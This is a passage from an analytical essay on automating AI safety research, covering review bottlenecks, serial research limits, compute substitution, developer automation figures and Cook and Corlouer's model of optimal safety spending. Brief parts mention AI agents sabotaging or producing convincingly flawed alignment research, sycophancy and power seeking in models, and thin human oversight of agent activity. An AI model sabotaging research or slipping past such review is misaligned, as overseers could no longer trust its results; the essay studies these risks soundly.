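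The time it takes to check a proposal affects how many agents a project can use. Say 1,000 agents each propose a solution and ten of the proposals are sound. If a test takes a minute, one computer can check them all in about 17 hours. If an expert needs a week for each, checking them all takes about twenty years of expert time, and adding more agents only lengthens the queue of unchecked proposals.

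Expert mistakes make this worse. Suppose the expert recognises every sound proposal but also approves 5% of the flawed ones. The approved list then holds ten sound proposals and about fifty flawed ones. A second reviewer who makes independent mistakes would cut the fifty to two or three, but one who makes the same mistakes would approve all fifty. Reviewers that are copies of one AI model may be much closer to the second case.

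*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that systematic errors of this kind could make automated alignment fail even if no agent deliberately sabotages the work. If the agents failed to find a solution, the developer would know and could hold back its next system, but if they produced flawed research that looked convincing, the developer would go ahead, believing the system was safe.

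Carlsmith is more hopeful. He would automate experimental work first and use it to find better ways to check conceptual work. For example, agents could run many experiments on how well AI assistants help people find flaws in an argument, including through factored cognition, which splits the argument into parts. They could also develop tools for looking inside a model to see how far to trust it. He expects companies to want many of the same techniques, because they too need to evaluate vague work such as business strategy. But he warns that the techniques could arrive too late if AI research speeds up first.

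Carlsmith and Soares differ on how much conceptual work has to come first. Soares's 25-year pieces are almost entirely conceptual, so agents that are good only at measurable work wouldn't speed them up. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that developers can build agents as good as the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances, and he expects such agents to help with the rest. He adds that conceptual research might be easier to automate in one respect, because it doesn't have to wait for experiments.

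### More copies or faster thinking

Adding more copies of a researcher doesn't shorten one of Soares's long pieces of research, but faster thinking does. For example, a piece of research might take 25 years, with 20 spent thinking and 5 waiting for experiments, and each step depending on the one before.

| Who does the work | Time to finish |
|---|---|
| One person | 25 years |
| 1,000 copies that think at human speed | 25 years |
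| One agent that thinks ten times as fast | 7 years |
| One agent that thinks 1,000 times as fast | Just over 5 years |
| One agent that thinks ten times as fast, with experiments that run twice as fast | 4.5 years |

Anthropic gives an example of a serial task that went faster. After a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude tested one setting after another until it found the cause. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that the work would normally take two to three days. This is a single case, chosen by the company that sells the agent, but it is relevant because it shows how long a chain of steps took, which the number of agents at work would not show.

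Once thinking is fast, experiments take up most of the time. Chen and colleagues warn that some dangerous behaviour may appear only after an agent has worked on a task for days. In their set-up, an agent could make 30 attempts in two days. If each experiment took three days, 30 attempts in a row would take three months. A developer could run more attempts side by side, but it couldn't use the results of one to plan the others. Chen and colleagues worry that safety would improve more slowly than capabilities, where developers get feedback sooner. They suggest training models to predict which experiments will work, so that researchers can skip the others.

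Better judgement can also shorten a chain, by avoiding steps that lead nowhere. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn during a session with Claude. It showed several models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A Claude model that was given the session's outcome rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. The figure for Opus 4.5, released about five months earlier, was 51%. This suggests that the models' judgement was improving. It doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when they had chosen badly.

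### How many copies a project can use

Copies are still valuable for work that can run in parallel. Trammell, whose robot factory illustrated the serial limits on research, has proposed a model for Epoch AI, a research institute, of how many of them a project can use. Unlike the standard economic models, Trammell's limits useful research effort to the smaller of two quantities:

useful effort = min(researchers available, researchers that current tools can coordinate)

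He calls the second quantity parallelization technology, which includes anything that helps people or agents divide up work, avoid duplication and combine their results. Suppose a developer has 1,000 agents and tools that can coordinate 1,000. If the number of agents grows tenfold a year and the capacity of the tools grows threefold, then after three years the developer has a million agents but can use only 27,000.

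Trammell applies this to a future in which AI has taken over AI research, and better algorithms let more agents run on the same chips. In the standard models, these extra agents find still better algorithms, and progress can accelerate without limit. He distinguishes three cases:

1. The tools improve at least as fast as the supply of research effort. The standard result then holds.
2. The tools improve more slowly than that supply, but faster than the technology the agents are working on. Progress still accelerates, but more gradually.
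3. The tools improve only fast enough to sustain steady growth. Automation may then raise the growth rate once, without making it rise indefinitely.

We can't tell from past growth which case to expect. If researchers have usually been the scarcer input, as Trammell believes, there is little historical evidence about what happens when they are plentiful. He still expects automation to produce an explosion in technology, though perhaps a later one.

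Adding AI agents to a team avoids most of the training costs behind Brooks's law, a big advantage over adding people, because each new copy starts out knowing what the others know. But copies also share their biases. In Trammell's example, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

Chen's agents converged in this way. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods were based on training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. In extra runs, an AI judge let through only methods it rated sufficiently novel. The winning methods then scored at least as well on the tests the agents could see, but in a separate audit the more novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

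Extra copies may also become less useful as their numbers grow, because a project can give the most easily divided tasks to the first copies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests this as a refinement to the usual equation. If the first doubling of agents speeds work up by 50%, the second by 30% and the third by 10%, eight times as many agents work about 2.1 times as fast. With a constant gain of 50% per doubling, they would work about 3.4 times as fast. If gains do shrink in this way, a funder who measured η on a small team of agents would expect too much from a large one.

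Trammell proposes a fairly simple test in which researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time and see when the extra agents begin to duplicate one another's work. Fixing the time would let them separate the effect of adding agents from the effect of the problem getting harder. The economists' historical data mix these two effects together. Chen's main runs all used five agents, so they don't show how much fifty or five thousand would have added.

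### When computing power runs short

Agents need chips to run experiments as well as to think. If a project has a hundred times as many agents but no more chips for experiments, its progress depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above one, more labour can make up for a shortage of computing power, but if it is below one, the shortage eventually limits how fast progress can go.

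The table shows how much research effort grows when labour increases but computing power for experiments stays the same, assuming both start out equally important.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times | 330 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | Almost 2 times |
| 0 | No change | No change | No change |

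In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When wages rise relative to the price of computing, a company is likely to use more computing per employee. The larger this increase is for a given change in relative prices, the higher σ is.

The first estimate was 2.58, near the top of the table. The second was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Both came from the same 27 yearly observations. They differ because each was calculated with a different quantity as the input to research.

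In the first version, the input is raw computing power. Its price fell steeply compared with wages, and companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, as one would expect if computing power can replace people. In the second version, the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the cost of each experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, which suggests that people could not replace experiments.

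Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one third of the computing used for training. This assumption determines how many large experiments a company can run, which is the focus of the second version, and they admit it could make that estimate badly wrong. The one-third ratio came from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Another estimate for the same company and year, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, puts about 90% of research computing into experiments and 10% into final training runs. These figures are very far apart, though they may be based on different definitions of research.

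Forecasts of runaway progress depend heavily on whether σ is above or below one. In Whitfill and Wu's model, with a fixed supply of chips and σ above one, progress can explode if the economists' φ and λ add up to more than one. If σ is below one, φ alone has to exceed one, which they find fairly implausible.

How far safety research can be spread over many workers depends largely on the type of work. Chen's agents needed one chip for half an hour per attempt, and conceptual research needs hardly any experiments. Studying how the largest models behave after different kinds of training is closer to Whitfill and Wu's second version. A team doing that work could have thousands of agents and still spend most of its time waiting for chips.

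Anthropic reported that safety work received about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in a sample week in July 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The share was about 12% for research driven by AI. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the same 6% to 12% as going to safety monitoring, which would leave less for research. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that the company called computing an imperfect measure of its attention to safety, since safety research can take a lot of time without needing as much computing as training a leading model.

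### Whether AI research speeds itself up

Agents that speed up safety research can also speed up the rest of AI research, and so bring AGI closer. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this would become self-sustaining, so that progress kept accelerating without more people or chips. More capable AI makes research more productive, research improves algorithms, and better algorithms make AI more capable. The strength of this loop is the product of its links:

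r × (gain in research effort from more capable AI) × (gain in capability from better algorithms) > 1

Here r is the return to research effort from the earlier discussion of software. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and estimate the last link at about 6.5 and r at about one. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents were launched. Multiplying the three estimates gives roughly 0.6, which is below the threshold of one but apparently rising.

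This calculation is very rough. Their list of growth estimates implies that r could be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.5, which would put the threshold anywhere from 6% to 38%. The observed 9% would be far too little if the threshold is 38% and more than enough if it is 6%. In a note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call the effect of better AI on research the most uncertain link and don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

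Even a strong loop might speed up progress only temporarily. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take half of the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total computing to 55% of what it was, and making it a hundred times as efficient cuts it to 50.5%. By then, almost all of the remaining computing goes to the process that AI can't improve. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest early gains where results are easy to verify. If the same is true of safety, agents could quickly fix the failures that have good tests, while those without good tests remained.

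*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a similar model to distinguish having more AI agents from having better ones. More efficient algorithms let more agents run on the same chips, which works like population growth. More capable AI raises the limit on what the agents can achieve together but doesn't increase their number, and in this model a fixed number of automated researchers can't keep research growing exponentially. Adding agents isn't enough either if essential tasks still need people.

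### What developers report

People are still involved in most AI research. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Mint reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. On this scale, leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

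These figures measure who does the work, not how much faster results arrive. Anthropic's June report came closer to measuring speed. The company's typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. None of these figures covers safety research separately from other work.

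Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this has already happened, and that Anthropic calls it a textbook case of Amdahl's law. People see very little of what the agents do. An automated system flags about 100,000 records of their activity a week for further automated review, and passes about 50 of them to a person.

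*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar shift at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's head of technology told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) each engineer completed per month. The paper's data covers 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

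The company reached its target after ten months. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, although some of that rise may have had other causes. He and colleagues compared each developer before and after adopting AI, allowed for changes that affected everyone, and estimated a gain of about 1.46 times. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on one AI tool rose about 20-fold per developer while output rose 1.7-fold, so spending on that tool per change rose more than tenfold.

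Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. If people had kept reviewing the same share at the same pace, the total could have grown only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer took on about twice as many, and automated review covered much of the rest. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. People also wrote less when they did review, and the share of changes with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

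He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures could miss problems that take longer to appear, such as code that is hard to maintain. A software company can usually undo a bad change once it notices the problem, but an AI developer that releases a dangerous system because of a flawed safety result may not be able to reverse the mistake.

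## A model of the best rate of spending on safety research

AI agents may make some safety research much faster, but a funder can't tell how much faster or how soon, and still has to decide each year how much to spend and how much to save. Cook and Corlouer modeled this decision for a single funder who controls all the money set aside for reducing AI risk.

### Money, research and influence

The funder's money, M, earns interest at a rate r and shrinks with spending on research, x_R, and on influence, x_I:

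dM/dt = r·M − x_R − x_I

Influence is control over how companies develop AGI, through personal contacts or laws. The growth rate r includes money from new donors as well as investment returns, so it can be high. With $4 billion growing at 20% a year, a funder who spends 5% still ends the year with about $4.6 billion.

Research follows the equation for the cost of research with one more term:

dR/dt = x_R^η · R^α − δ·R

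The last term is depreciation. With a stock of 100 units and δ at 3%, the field must produce three units a year to keep the stock constant.

Influence, I, has a similar equation with its own exponents:

dI/dt = x_I^η_I · I^α_I · c(t) − δ_I·I

The extra factor c(t) allows for competition, since other groups also want to influence AI developers. Cook and Corlouer set it to 1 for 2015 and 0.6 for 2022, and let it fall as low as 0.02, at which point the same spending would buy a fiftieth as much influence as in 2015. Influence also fades, because the companies that listen to the funder may fall behind others that don't. Their best guess is that half of it is gone after 2.8 years.

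### From preparedness to the chance of success

The funder needs both stocks. Safety methods are of little use if developers ignore them, and developers who want to listen need methods to adopt. Cook and Corlouer combine the two into a single number, preparedness:

S = (γ·R^ρ + (1 − γ)·I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here γ is the weight on research, and ρ controls how well one stock can replace the other. The model uses γ = 0.6 and ρ = 0.3. At those values, 30 units of research and no influence give a preparedness of 5.5, while 20 units of research and 10 of influence give 15.4. If the two were perfect substitutes (ρ = 1), research alone would be better, giving 18 compared with 16 for the mix.

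The success curve converts preparedness into the chance that AGI goes well if it arrives at that moment:

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l·(S − S₀)))

(The paper's technical section omits the "1 /" from this formula, which would give values above one.) S₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance, and l sets how steeply the curve rises. Cook and Corlouer tried three levels of difficulty. The last two columns below are calculated from their inputs.

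| Difficulty | Chance of success if AGI had come in 2022 | l | Extra preparedness needed for a 50% chance | Gain from the first extra unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 0.20 | 5.5 units | 3.9 percentage points |
| Medium | 10% | 0.10 | 22 units | 0.9 points |
| Hard | 4% | 0.05 | 64 units | 0.2 points |

In the hard case, the funder starts on the flat part of the curve, where a little more research does almost nothing.

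Since nobody knows when AGI will arrive, the funder maximises an average over possible dates:

U = ∫ Q(t) · p(t) · e^(−d·t) dt

The function p(t) gives the probability that AGI arrives at time t. The discount rate d accounts for other disasters that might make the work pointless before then. At the model's discount rate of 2% a year, a success in 2100 counts for 21% as much as one in 2022.

Suppose AGI will arrive in either 2030 or 2040. A funder who spends early would have a 40% chance of success if it arrives in 2030 and 50% if it arrives in 2040. A funder who saves would have a 20% chance in 2030 and 80% in 2040. If the two dates are equally likely, saving is better, with a 50% overall chance of success against 45%, before discounting. If 2030 has a 70% probability, spending early is better, with 43% against 38%.

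### Finding the best schedule

Optimal control is the branch of mathematics that finds the best way to vary something continuously over time, such as a rocket's thrust or a foundation's budget. A funder can't choose each year's spending separately, because it changes what the funder has to work with in every later year.

A two-year version of the model shows the trade-off. A funder has $100 million, savings earn 20%, η is 0.3 and α is zero. If only the research finished by the end of the second year matters, the best plan is to spend $48 million now and the remaining $52 million, by then worth $62 million, next year. Diminishing returns favour an even split, but interest makes it better to spend more in the second year. If there is instead a 30% chance that AGI arrives after the first year, and the chance of success rises in proportion to research, the best plan is to spend $61 million now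 and the rest, by then worth $47 million, next year.

In both plans, the funder can't gain by moving a dollar from one year to the other. Optimal control applies the same test at every moment. For research, the condition is

v_R · η · x_R^(η−1) · R^α = v_M

The term v_M on the right is how much one more dollar in the bank would add to the funder's final score. The term v_R on the left is how much one more unit of research would add, and the rest of the left side is the number of units that the last dollar buys. If the left side is larger, the funder should spend more now. The same kind of condition applies to influence. Other equations describe how v_M and v_R change over time. For instance, a dollar held today is worth more than one held next year because it earns interest in the meantime.

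Cook and Corlouer can't solve these equations by hand, so they use a computer to search for a schedule that satisfies all of them and leaves no money at the end. The search can stop at a schedule that is better than every slightly different one but isn't the best overall, as a walker who always goes uphill may end up on the lower of two peaks. The S-shaped success curve makes this more likely, because spending fast now and saving to spend heavily later can each be better than similar schedules. They used extra methods to avoid this but can't guarantee that they found the best schedule every time.

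### The guesses behind the numbers

The model has around 40 inputs, and the values are Cook's quick guesses. These are the main ones:

| Input | Best guess | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Starting capital | $4 billion | $1 billion to $15 billion |
| Growth of capital in 2022 | 20% a year | 5% to 40% |
| Growth of capital eventually | 8.5% a year | 3% to 15% |
| Returns to spending on research, η | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
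| Returns to the research stock, α | 0 | −1.5 to 1 |
| Depreciation of research, δ | 3% a year | 1% to 20% |
| Returns to spending on influence | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Returns to the influence stock | 0.3 | −0.75 to 1 |
| Discount rate, d | 2% a year | 0.5% to 5% |

Cook estimated that donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money, had about $32 billion in capital, and that roughly 15% of it would go to AI risk. The capital figure went out of date almost immediately, because more than half of the $32 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the month after the paper came out.

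Cook's depreciation rate of 3% a year may be too low. To estimate it, he asked how much of today's research on language models would still be useful if AGI didn't arrive until 2050, and guessed between 1% and 30%. He spread that loss over 38 years, although 2050 was only 28 years away. Over 28 years, the same guesses imply a loss of 4% to 16% a year. Safety research that isn't about language models may stay useful longer, though.

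### How much the funder should spend

With these inputs, the best average spending rate for 2022 to 2030 was between about 5% and 35% of capital a year, depending on the difficulty and on when the funder expects AGI:

| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6% to 8% | 5% to 9% |

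There are two ranges because the paper gives different figures in different places. In most of the nine cases, the money divides roughly equally between research and influence.

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were then spending at most 3%. That estimate is also uncertain. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021, and Cook and Corlouer assumed that a sixth of its $17.8 billion would eventually go to the subject. If the share were smaller, the spending rate would be higher.

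The earlier AGI is likely to arrive, the faster a funder should spend, however hard the safety problem is. A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is likely by 2030, but slower spending if it is likely to take until 2040 or 2050. Cook and Corlouer explain this by the shape of the success curve. A funder who can reach the steep part soon should spend heavily until they get there, while one who will stay on the flat part whatever they do should spend more steadily. Saving for a late arrival while expecting an early one made sense only occasionally, for example when success was unlikely at first but a few decades of preparation would bring the funder to the steep part.

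Cook and Corlouer compared the best schedule in each case with spending a constant 4% a year, half on research and half on influence. The best schedule improved the funder's score by 39% in the medium case with a 2030 median, by 15% with a 2040 median, and by less than 2% in the hard case with a 2050 median. These are relative gains, so a 15% improvement might raise a score from 0.28 to 0.32. For comparison, starting with 50% more money raised the score by 22%.

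All of these schedules assume that the funder knows the inputs. In an appendix to Cook and Corlouer's November 2022 paper, Cook tried to allow for uncertainty about them. He repeatedly drew nearly every input at random from a range and looked for simple rules that did well on average. Among rules with a single fixed spending rate, the best was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best rule was about 8% before and 6% after. Cook warned that he had used few samples, but this is probably the fairest summary of what the model implies for a funder who doesn't trust the inputs. It is a much weaker criticism of existing funders than a rate of 12% or 30% would be. A funder spending 3% would have to increase its budget by a third to reach 4%, or double it to reach 6%.

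Cook and Corlouer also built an alternate model in which the funder, or a team, can either build up capacity, such as skills and trust, or use it up on work that helps immediately but soon goes out of date, which they call crunching. In this model, the team should crunch with 5% to 10% of its capacity each year if the median arrival date is 2030, and with at most 3% for the later dates. The curve they fitted to AGI dates gave almost no chance of arrival in the first few years, and they note that allowing for such a chance would raise the initial rate.

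Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used both models to estimate how much a funder gains by correcting a mistaken forecast. He compared a forecast with a median of 2027 to one with a median of 2039. In the main model, a funder who was sure of the wrong forecast could gain roughly 20% by switching to the right schedule for one of the two mistakes, and 35% to 40% for the other. His summary and his analysis disagree about which mistake is worse. A funder who only moved from 40% to 60% confidence in the early forecast would gain very little. Cook thought that funders were spending too slowly even if the later forecast was right.

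### Changing the direction of costs

Cook and Corlouer changed α from zero to 0.5 and to −0.5, kept the other inputs fixed, and found that a funder should spend faster whether costs fall or rise. They graph the spending schedules but don't state how much faster the spending is.

The result is hard to interpret because changing α changes the cost of research today as well as whether that cost rises or falls as results accumulate. If the stock is 100 units, R^α is 10 when α is 0.5 and 0.1 when α is −0.5. On the same budget, the falling-cost field is then a hundred times as productive as the rising-cost field from the start. A cleaner test would rescale the equation so that all three fields start at the same pace, as in the earlier example where each began with ten units a year. Cook and Corlouer mention no such adjustment, so part of what they found may be due to research being very cheap or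 very expensive at the outset.

Cook's December 2022 follow-up doesn't explain why rising costs should call for faster spending. Some recent models also support early safety work, but for a different reason. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power among making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. By default, the company takes 18 months to go from AI that can do all software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. A catastrophe can happen at any time in that period, and safety knowledge reduces the risk from the moment the company gains it, so earlier knowledge protects the company for longer. Gan finds that when the computing power for extra safety work is diverted from serving customers, the company should usually do more of that work early.

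This gives a reason to hurry even if the cost of research never changes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the same basic model. In it, the pace of safety research depends on the share of computing it gets and on how capable AI is, but not on how much safety knowledge already exists, so α is zero in Cook and Corlouer's terms. Gan's result therefore can't explain why a funder should spend faster when α is −0.5 than when it is zero. It does suggest that Cook and Corlouer's model understates the case for early research if AI can cause a catastrophe before AGI arrives, because they count success only at the moment of arrival.

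### Limits of the model

Cook and Corlouer consider the treatment of outside research the model's biggest weakness, especially for people who expect AGI to take a long time. All research in the model comes from the funder's own spending. Leaving out research by universities and companies does no harm if they produce only a little, but if they produce a lot, the funder's schedule hardly matters. Cook and Corlouer suggest adding a term for outside research to the growth equation.

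Cook and Corlouer also assume that the funder can't affect when AGI arrives. In practice, influence over developers might delay it, and spending on AI risk might draw attention to AI and bring it closer. The main equations also leave out the possibility that more capable AI could speed up safety research. Cook and Corlouer expected these effects to change their results little, except for a possible delay to AGI when it is far off. Their expectation was more plausible in 2022, before AI agents could carry out safety experiments by themselves.

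In the model, η and α are constant, so multiplying the budget by ten always doubles the pace of research, even if the funder has already paid for every good project it can find. In practice, the extra money might achieve nothing, or do harm if careless spending damaged the field's reputation. Cook and Corlouer thought funders had too few people to vet projects and too few projects that could absorb much more money. They expected these shortages to ease as funders started new projects, which would be a reason to spend less at first and more later.

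Money left over at the end also has no value in the model, although a real foundation could spend it on other causes. Real funders also have to consider what other funders will spend. If a foundation expects a larger one to spend heavily in the next few years, diminishing returns give it a reason to spend later. A model with one funder can be used to find the best total spending, but not how several funders with different forecasts would reach it.

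Cook and Corlouer found that a "fire alarm", a six-month warning before AGI in which the funder could spend a tenth of its money, raised the score by 36%. The fire alarm results have a technical fault, however. To represent worse returns during the warning, Cook and Corlouer lowered η for research from 0.3 to 0.05, but whether this makes returns worse depends on the unit of money. If $100 million is counted as 100, raising it to the power η gives 4.0 before the warning and 1.3 during it. If it is counted as 0.1 billion, the results are 0.5 and 0.9, so the same money appears to achieve more during the warning. The main results assume no warning, so the fault doesn't affect them.

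The columns in Cook and Corlouer's table of spending rates are best read today as years until AGI, not as calendar dates. The three median dates were 8, 18 and 28 years away in 2022. A funder in 2026 who expects AGI around 2034 is therefore closest to the first column, while one who still expects it around 2030 has about four years, half the shortest time in the table.

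## Why both rising and falling costs can favour earlier spending

When results make later research cheaper, a funder has an obvious reason to spend early, because early work then saves money on later work. The reason is less obvious when results make later research more expensive. Cook and Corlouer found that the funder in their model should spend early in that case too, but they left explaining why to future work. The calculations below come from a separate, much simpler model in which the funder buys only research, which makes it easier to see how α affects the timing of spending.

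### Counting effort instead of results

The stock of research grows as before:

dR/dt = x^η · R^α − δ·R

Now replace R with a new variable, Z = R^(1−α). Z changes at (1−α)·R^(−α) times the rate at which R changes, so the equation becomes

dZ/dt = (1−α) · (x^η − δ·Z)

The substitution removes the term R^α. If we call x^η the effort a funder puts in per year, Z is proportional to the total effort needed to build the stock from nothing. For the trench that starts in soft ground and ends in rock, R would be the metres dug and Z would be proportional to the days of labour. The substitution works for any α below 1, the top of Cook's range.

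Suppose first that research never goes out of date. Z is then the total effort so far, and α only determines how much research that effort produces. Since more effort always means more research, a funder who knows when AGI will arrive should follow the same schedule whether costs rise, fall or stay constant. In a rising-cost field, early results take less effort than later ones, but the funder has to get the early ones first, and getting them all takes the same total effort whichever years the work is done in.

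So α can affect the timing only through something this version leaves out. The candidates are depreciation, uncertainty about the date, and the shape of the success curve.

### When the funder knows the date

Economists studied a similar problem for firms long before anyone applied it to AI safety. Lucas's *Optimal Management of a Research and Development Project* (1971) models a single project that costs money until it is finished and pays off only then. Grossman and Shapiro's *Optimal Dynamic R&D Programs* (1985) extends his analysis. The firm in their model must make a known amount of progress to win a prize, and faces diminishing returns to spending at any one time.

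The firm should increase its spending over time, just fast enough that the extra progress from the last dollar falls at the interest rate. Grossman and Shapiro credit this rule to Lucas. If the interest rate is zero, the firm should spend the same amount every year. If spending x produces progress of x^η, spending should grow at r/(1−η) a year, where r is the interest rate. With Cook and Corlouer's long-run interest rate of 8.5% and their η of 0.3, spending should grow at 12.1% a year, whatever the value of α.

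Depreciation changes this, because effort made early has longer to lose its value. The growth rate of spending becomes

g = (r + (1−α)·δ) / (1−η)

The table applies the formula to a funder with $4 billion, 18 years until AGI and depreciation of 3% a year. The 2040 median was 18 years away when Cook and Corlouer published their model.

| | α = 0.5 | α = 0 | α = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of spending | 14.3% a year | 16.4% a year | 18.6% a year |
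| Spending rate at the start | 3.2% of capital a year | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Initial spending | $126 million a year | $100 million | $79 million |
| Final spending, compared with initial | 13 times | 19 times | 28 times |

Rising costs therefore favour later spending here, the opposite of the published result, because losing 3% of the stock wastes a different share of the effort in each of the three fields. In the rising-cost field (α = −0.5), the last units took the most effort, so replacing 3% of the stock takes 4.5% of the effort that went into the whole. In the falling-cost field (α = 0.5), it takes only 1.5%. Early effort is therefore lost three times as fast in the rising-cost field as in the falling-cost one.

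Faster depreciation makes the gap much wider. At 12% a year, the fastest loss that Cook himself calculated for research on language models, the starting rates would be about 1.5%, 0.5% and 0.15%. A funder in a rising-cost field would start with only about $6 million a year and leave most of its spending to the last five years. (This assumes that it could then find enough good people to spend the money on, which the serial view of research gives strong reasons to doubt.)

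These answers don't depend on how much research the field starts with, because the starting stock adds the same amount to Z at the end whatever the funder does. The choice of units therefore can't be the reason rising costs favour delay.

Letting the funder choose its own finishing date doesn't strengthen the case for hurrying either. Grossman and Shapiro found that a firm with further to go should work less intensively at every stage, take longer, and reach the same intensity at the end. Rising costs lengthen that distance when it is measured in effort. Raising the stock from 1 to 2.2 takes 0.97 units of effort if α is 0.5, 1.2 if it is zero and 1.51 if it is −0.5. Their firm would therefore start most slowly when α is −0.5.

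With constant costs, the known-date funder's spending rate rises from 2.5% of capital to 6.6% after eight years. Cook and Corlouer's model gave an average of about 12% over the first eight years in the medium case with a 2040 median. Their funder also buys influence, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the urgency in their results probably comes from the chance that AGI arrives well before the median date.

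### When the date is uncertain

A two-period example shows the effect of an uncertain AGI arrival date. The funder has a budget of 1 and a starting stock of 1. There is no interest or depreciation, η is 0.5, and AGI is equally likely to arrive at the end of either period. Because 1 raised to any power is 1, research initially costs the same in all three fields, which differ only in how that cost changes later.

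Effort in the first period helps at both possible dates, while effort in the second helps only if AGI arrives late. Let v₁ be what one more unit of effort would add to the chance of success if AGI arrives at the early date, and v₂ the same for the late date. If s is the share of the budget spent in the first period, the best split satisfies

s / (1−s) = (1 + v₁/v₂)²

When effort is equally valuable at both dates, the right-hand side is 4 and the funder should spend 80% immediately. When effort can't change the outcome at the early date, v₁ is zero and the funder should split the spending evenly.

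Suppose the chance of success is proportional to the stock of research. The best share to spend in the first period is then about 78% when costs fall (α = 0.5), 80% when they are constant (α = 0) and 81% when they rise (α = −0.5), so rising costs now favour earlier spending. Each unit of effort adds R^α units of research, so when costs rise, it adds more while the stock is small. Effort is therefore more valuable for the early date than for the late one, and only first-period spending can help at the early date.

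The differences are tiny, though, and the probability of an early arrival matters far more. With constant costs, raising that probability from 30% to 70% increases the best share to spend in the first period from 67% to 92%.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) makes the general argument that, all else being equal, earlier work on existential risks is better, because nobody knows when each risk will arrive, extra work has diminishing returns, and more people will probably work on these risks later. The first two reasons are enough to produce the 80% in the example. The third would raise that share, since newcomers would supply some of the later effort.

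An uncertain deadline doesn't always favour early spending. *Risky R & D with Rivalry* (Kamien and Schwartz, 1974) models a firm that doesn't know how much work its project needs or whether a rival will finish first. The firm's planned spending still rises over time if the chance of success from a bit more effort grows as work accumulates and the threat from rivals doesn't shrink. The threat may even make the firm spend less at first and more later than it would without rivals, but Kamien and Schwartz couldn't establish whether this happens.

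Two differences between the firm and the safety funder explain much of the contrast. First, if a rival wins, the firm stops spending and keeps its remaining money, which is a reason not to commit too much early. In Cook and Corlouer's model, savings are worth nothing once AGI arrives. Second, the firm earns nothing from an unfinished project, whereas in the two-period example all research raises the chance of success.

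Aldrich and Morton (1975) extended the earlier models by letting the value of finishing depend on the date. Messica and David, in *Optimal expenditure patterns for risky R&D projects with time-dependent returns*, found that the best pattern of spending over time then resembles the pattern of expected returns, at least when the chance of completion from further work is constant. A safety funder's expected return shrinks as it becomes more likely that AGI will already have arrived, so their result would also favour earlier spending.

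### When success needs a minimum amount of research

So far we have assumed that every unit of research is equally useful. Suppose instead that AGI goes well if the stock of research has reached 2.2, and badly otherwise.

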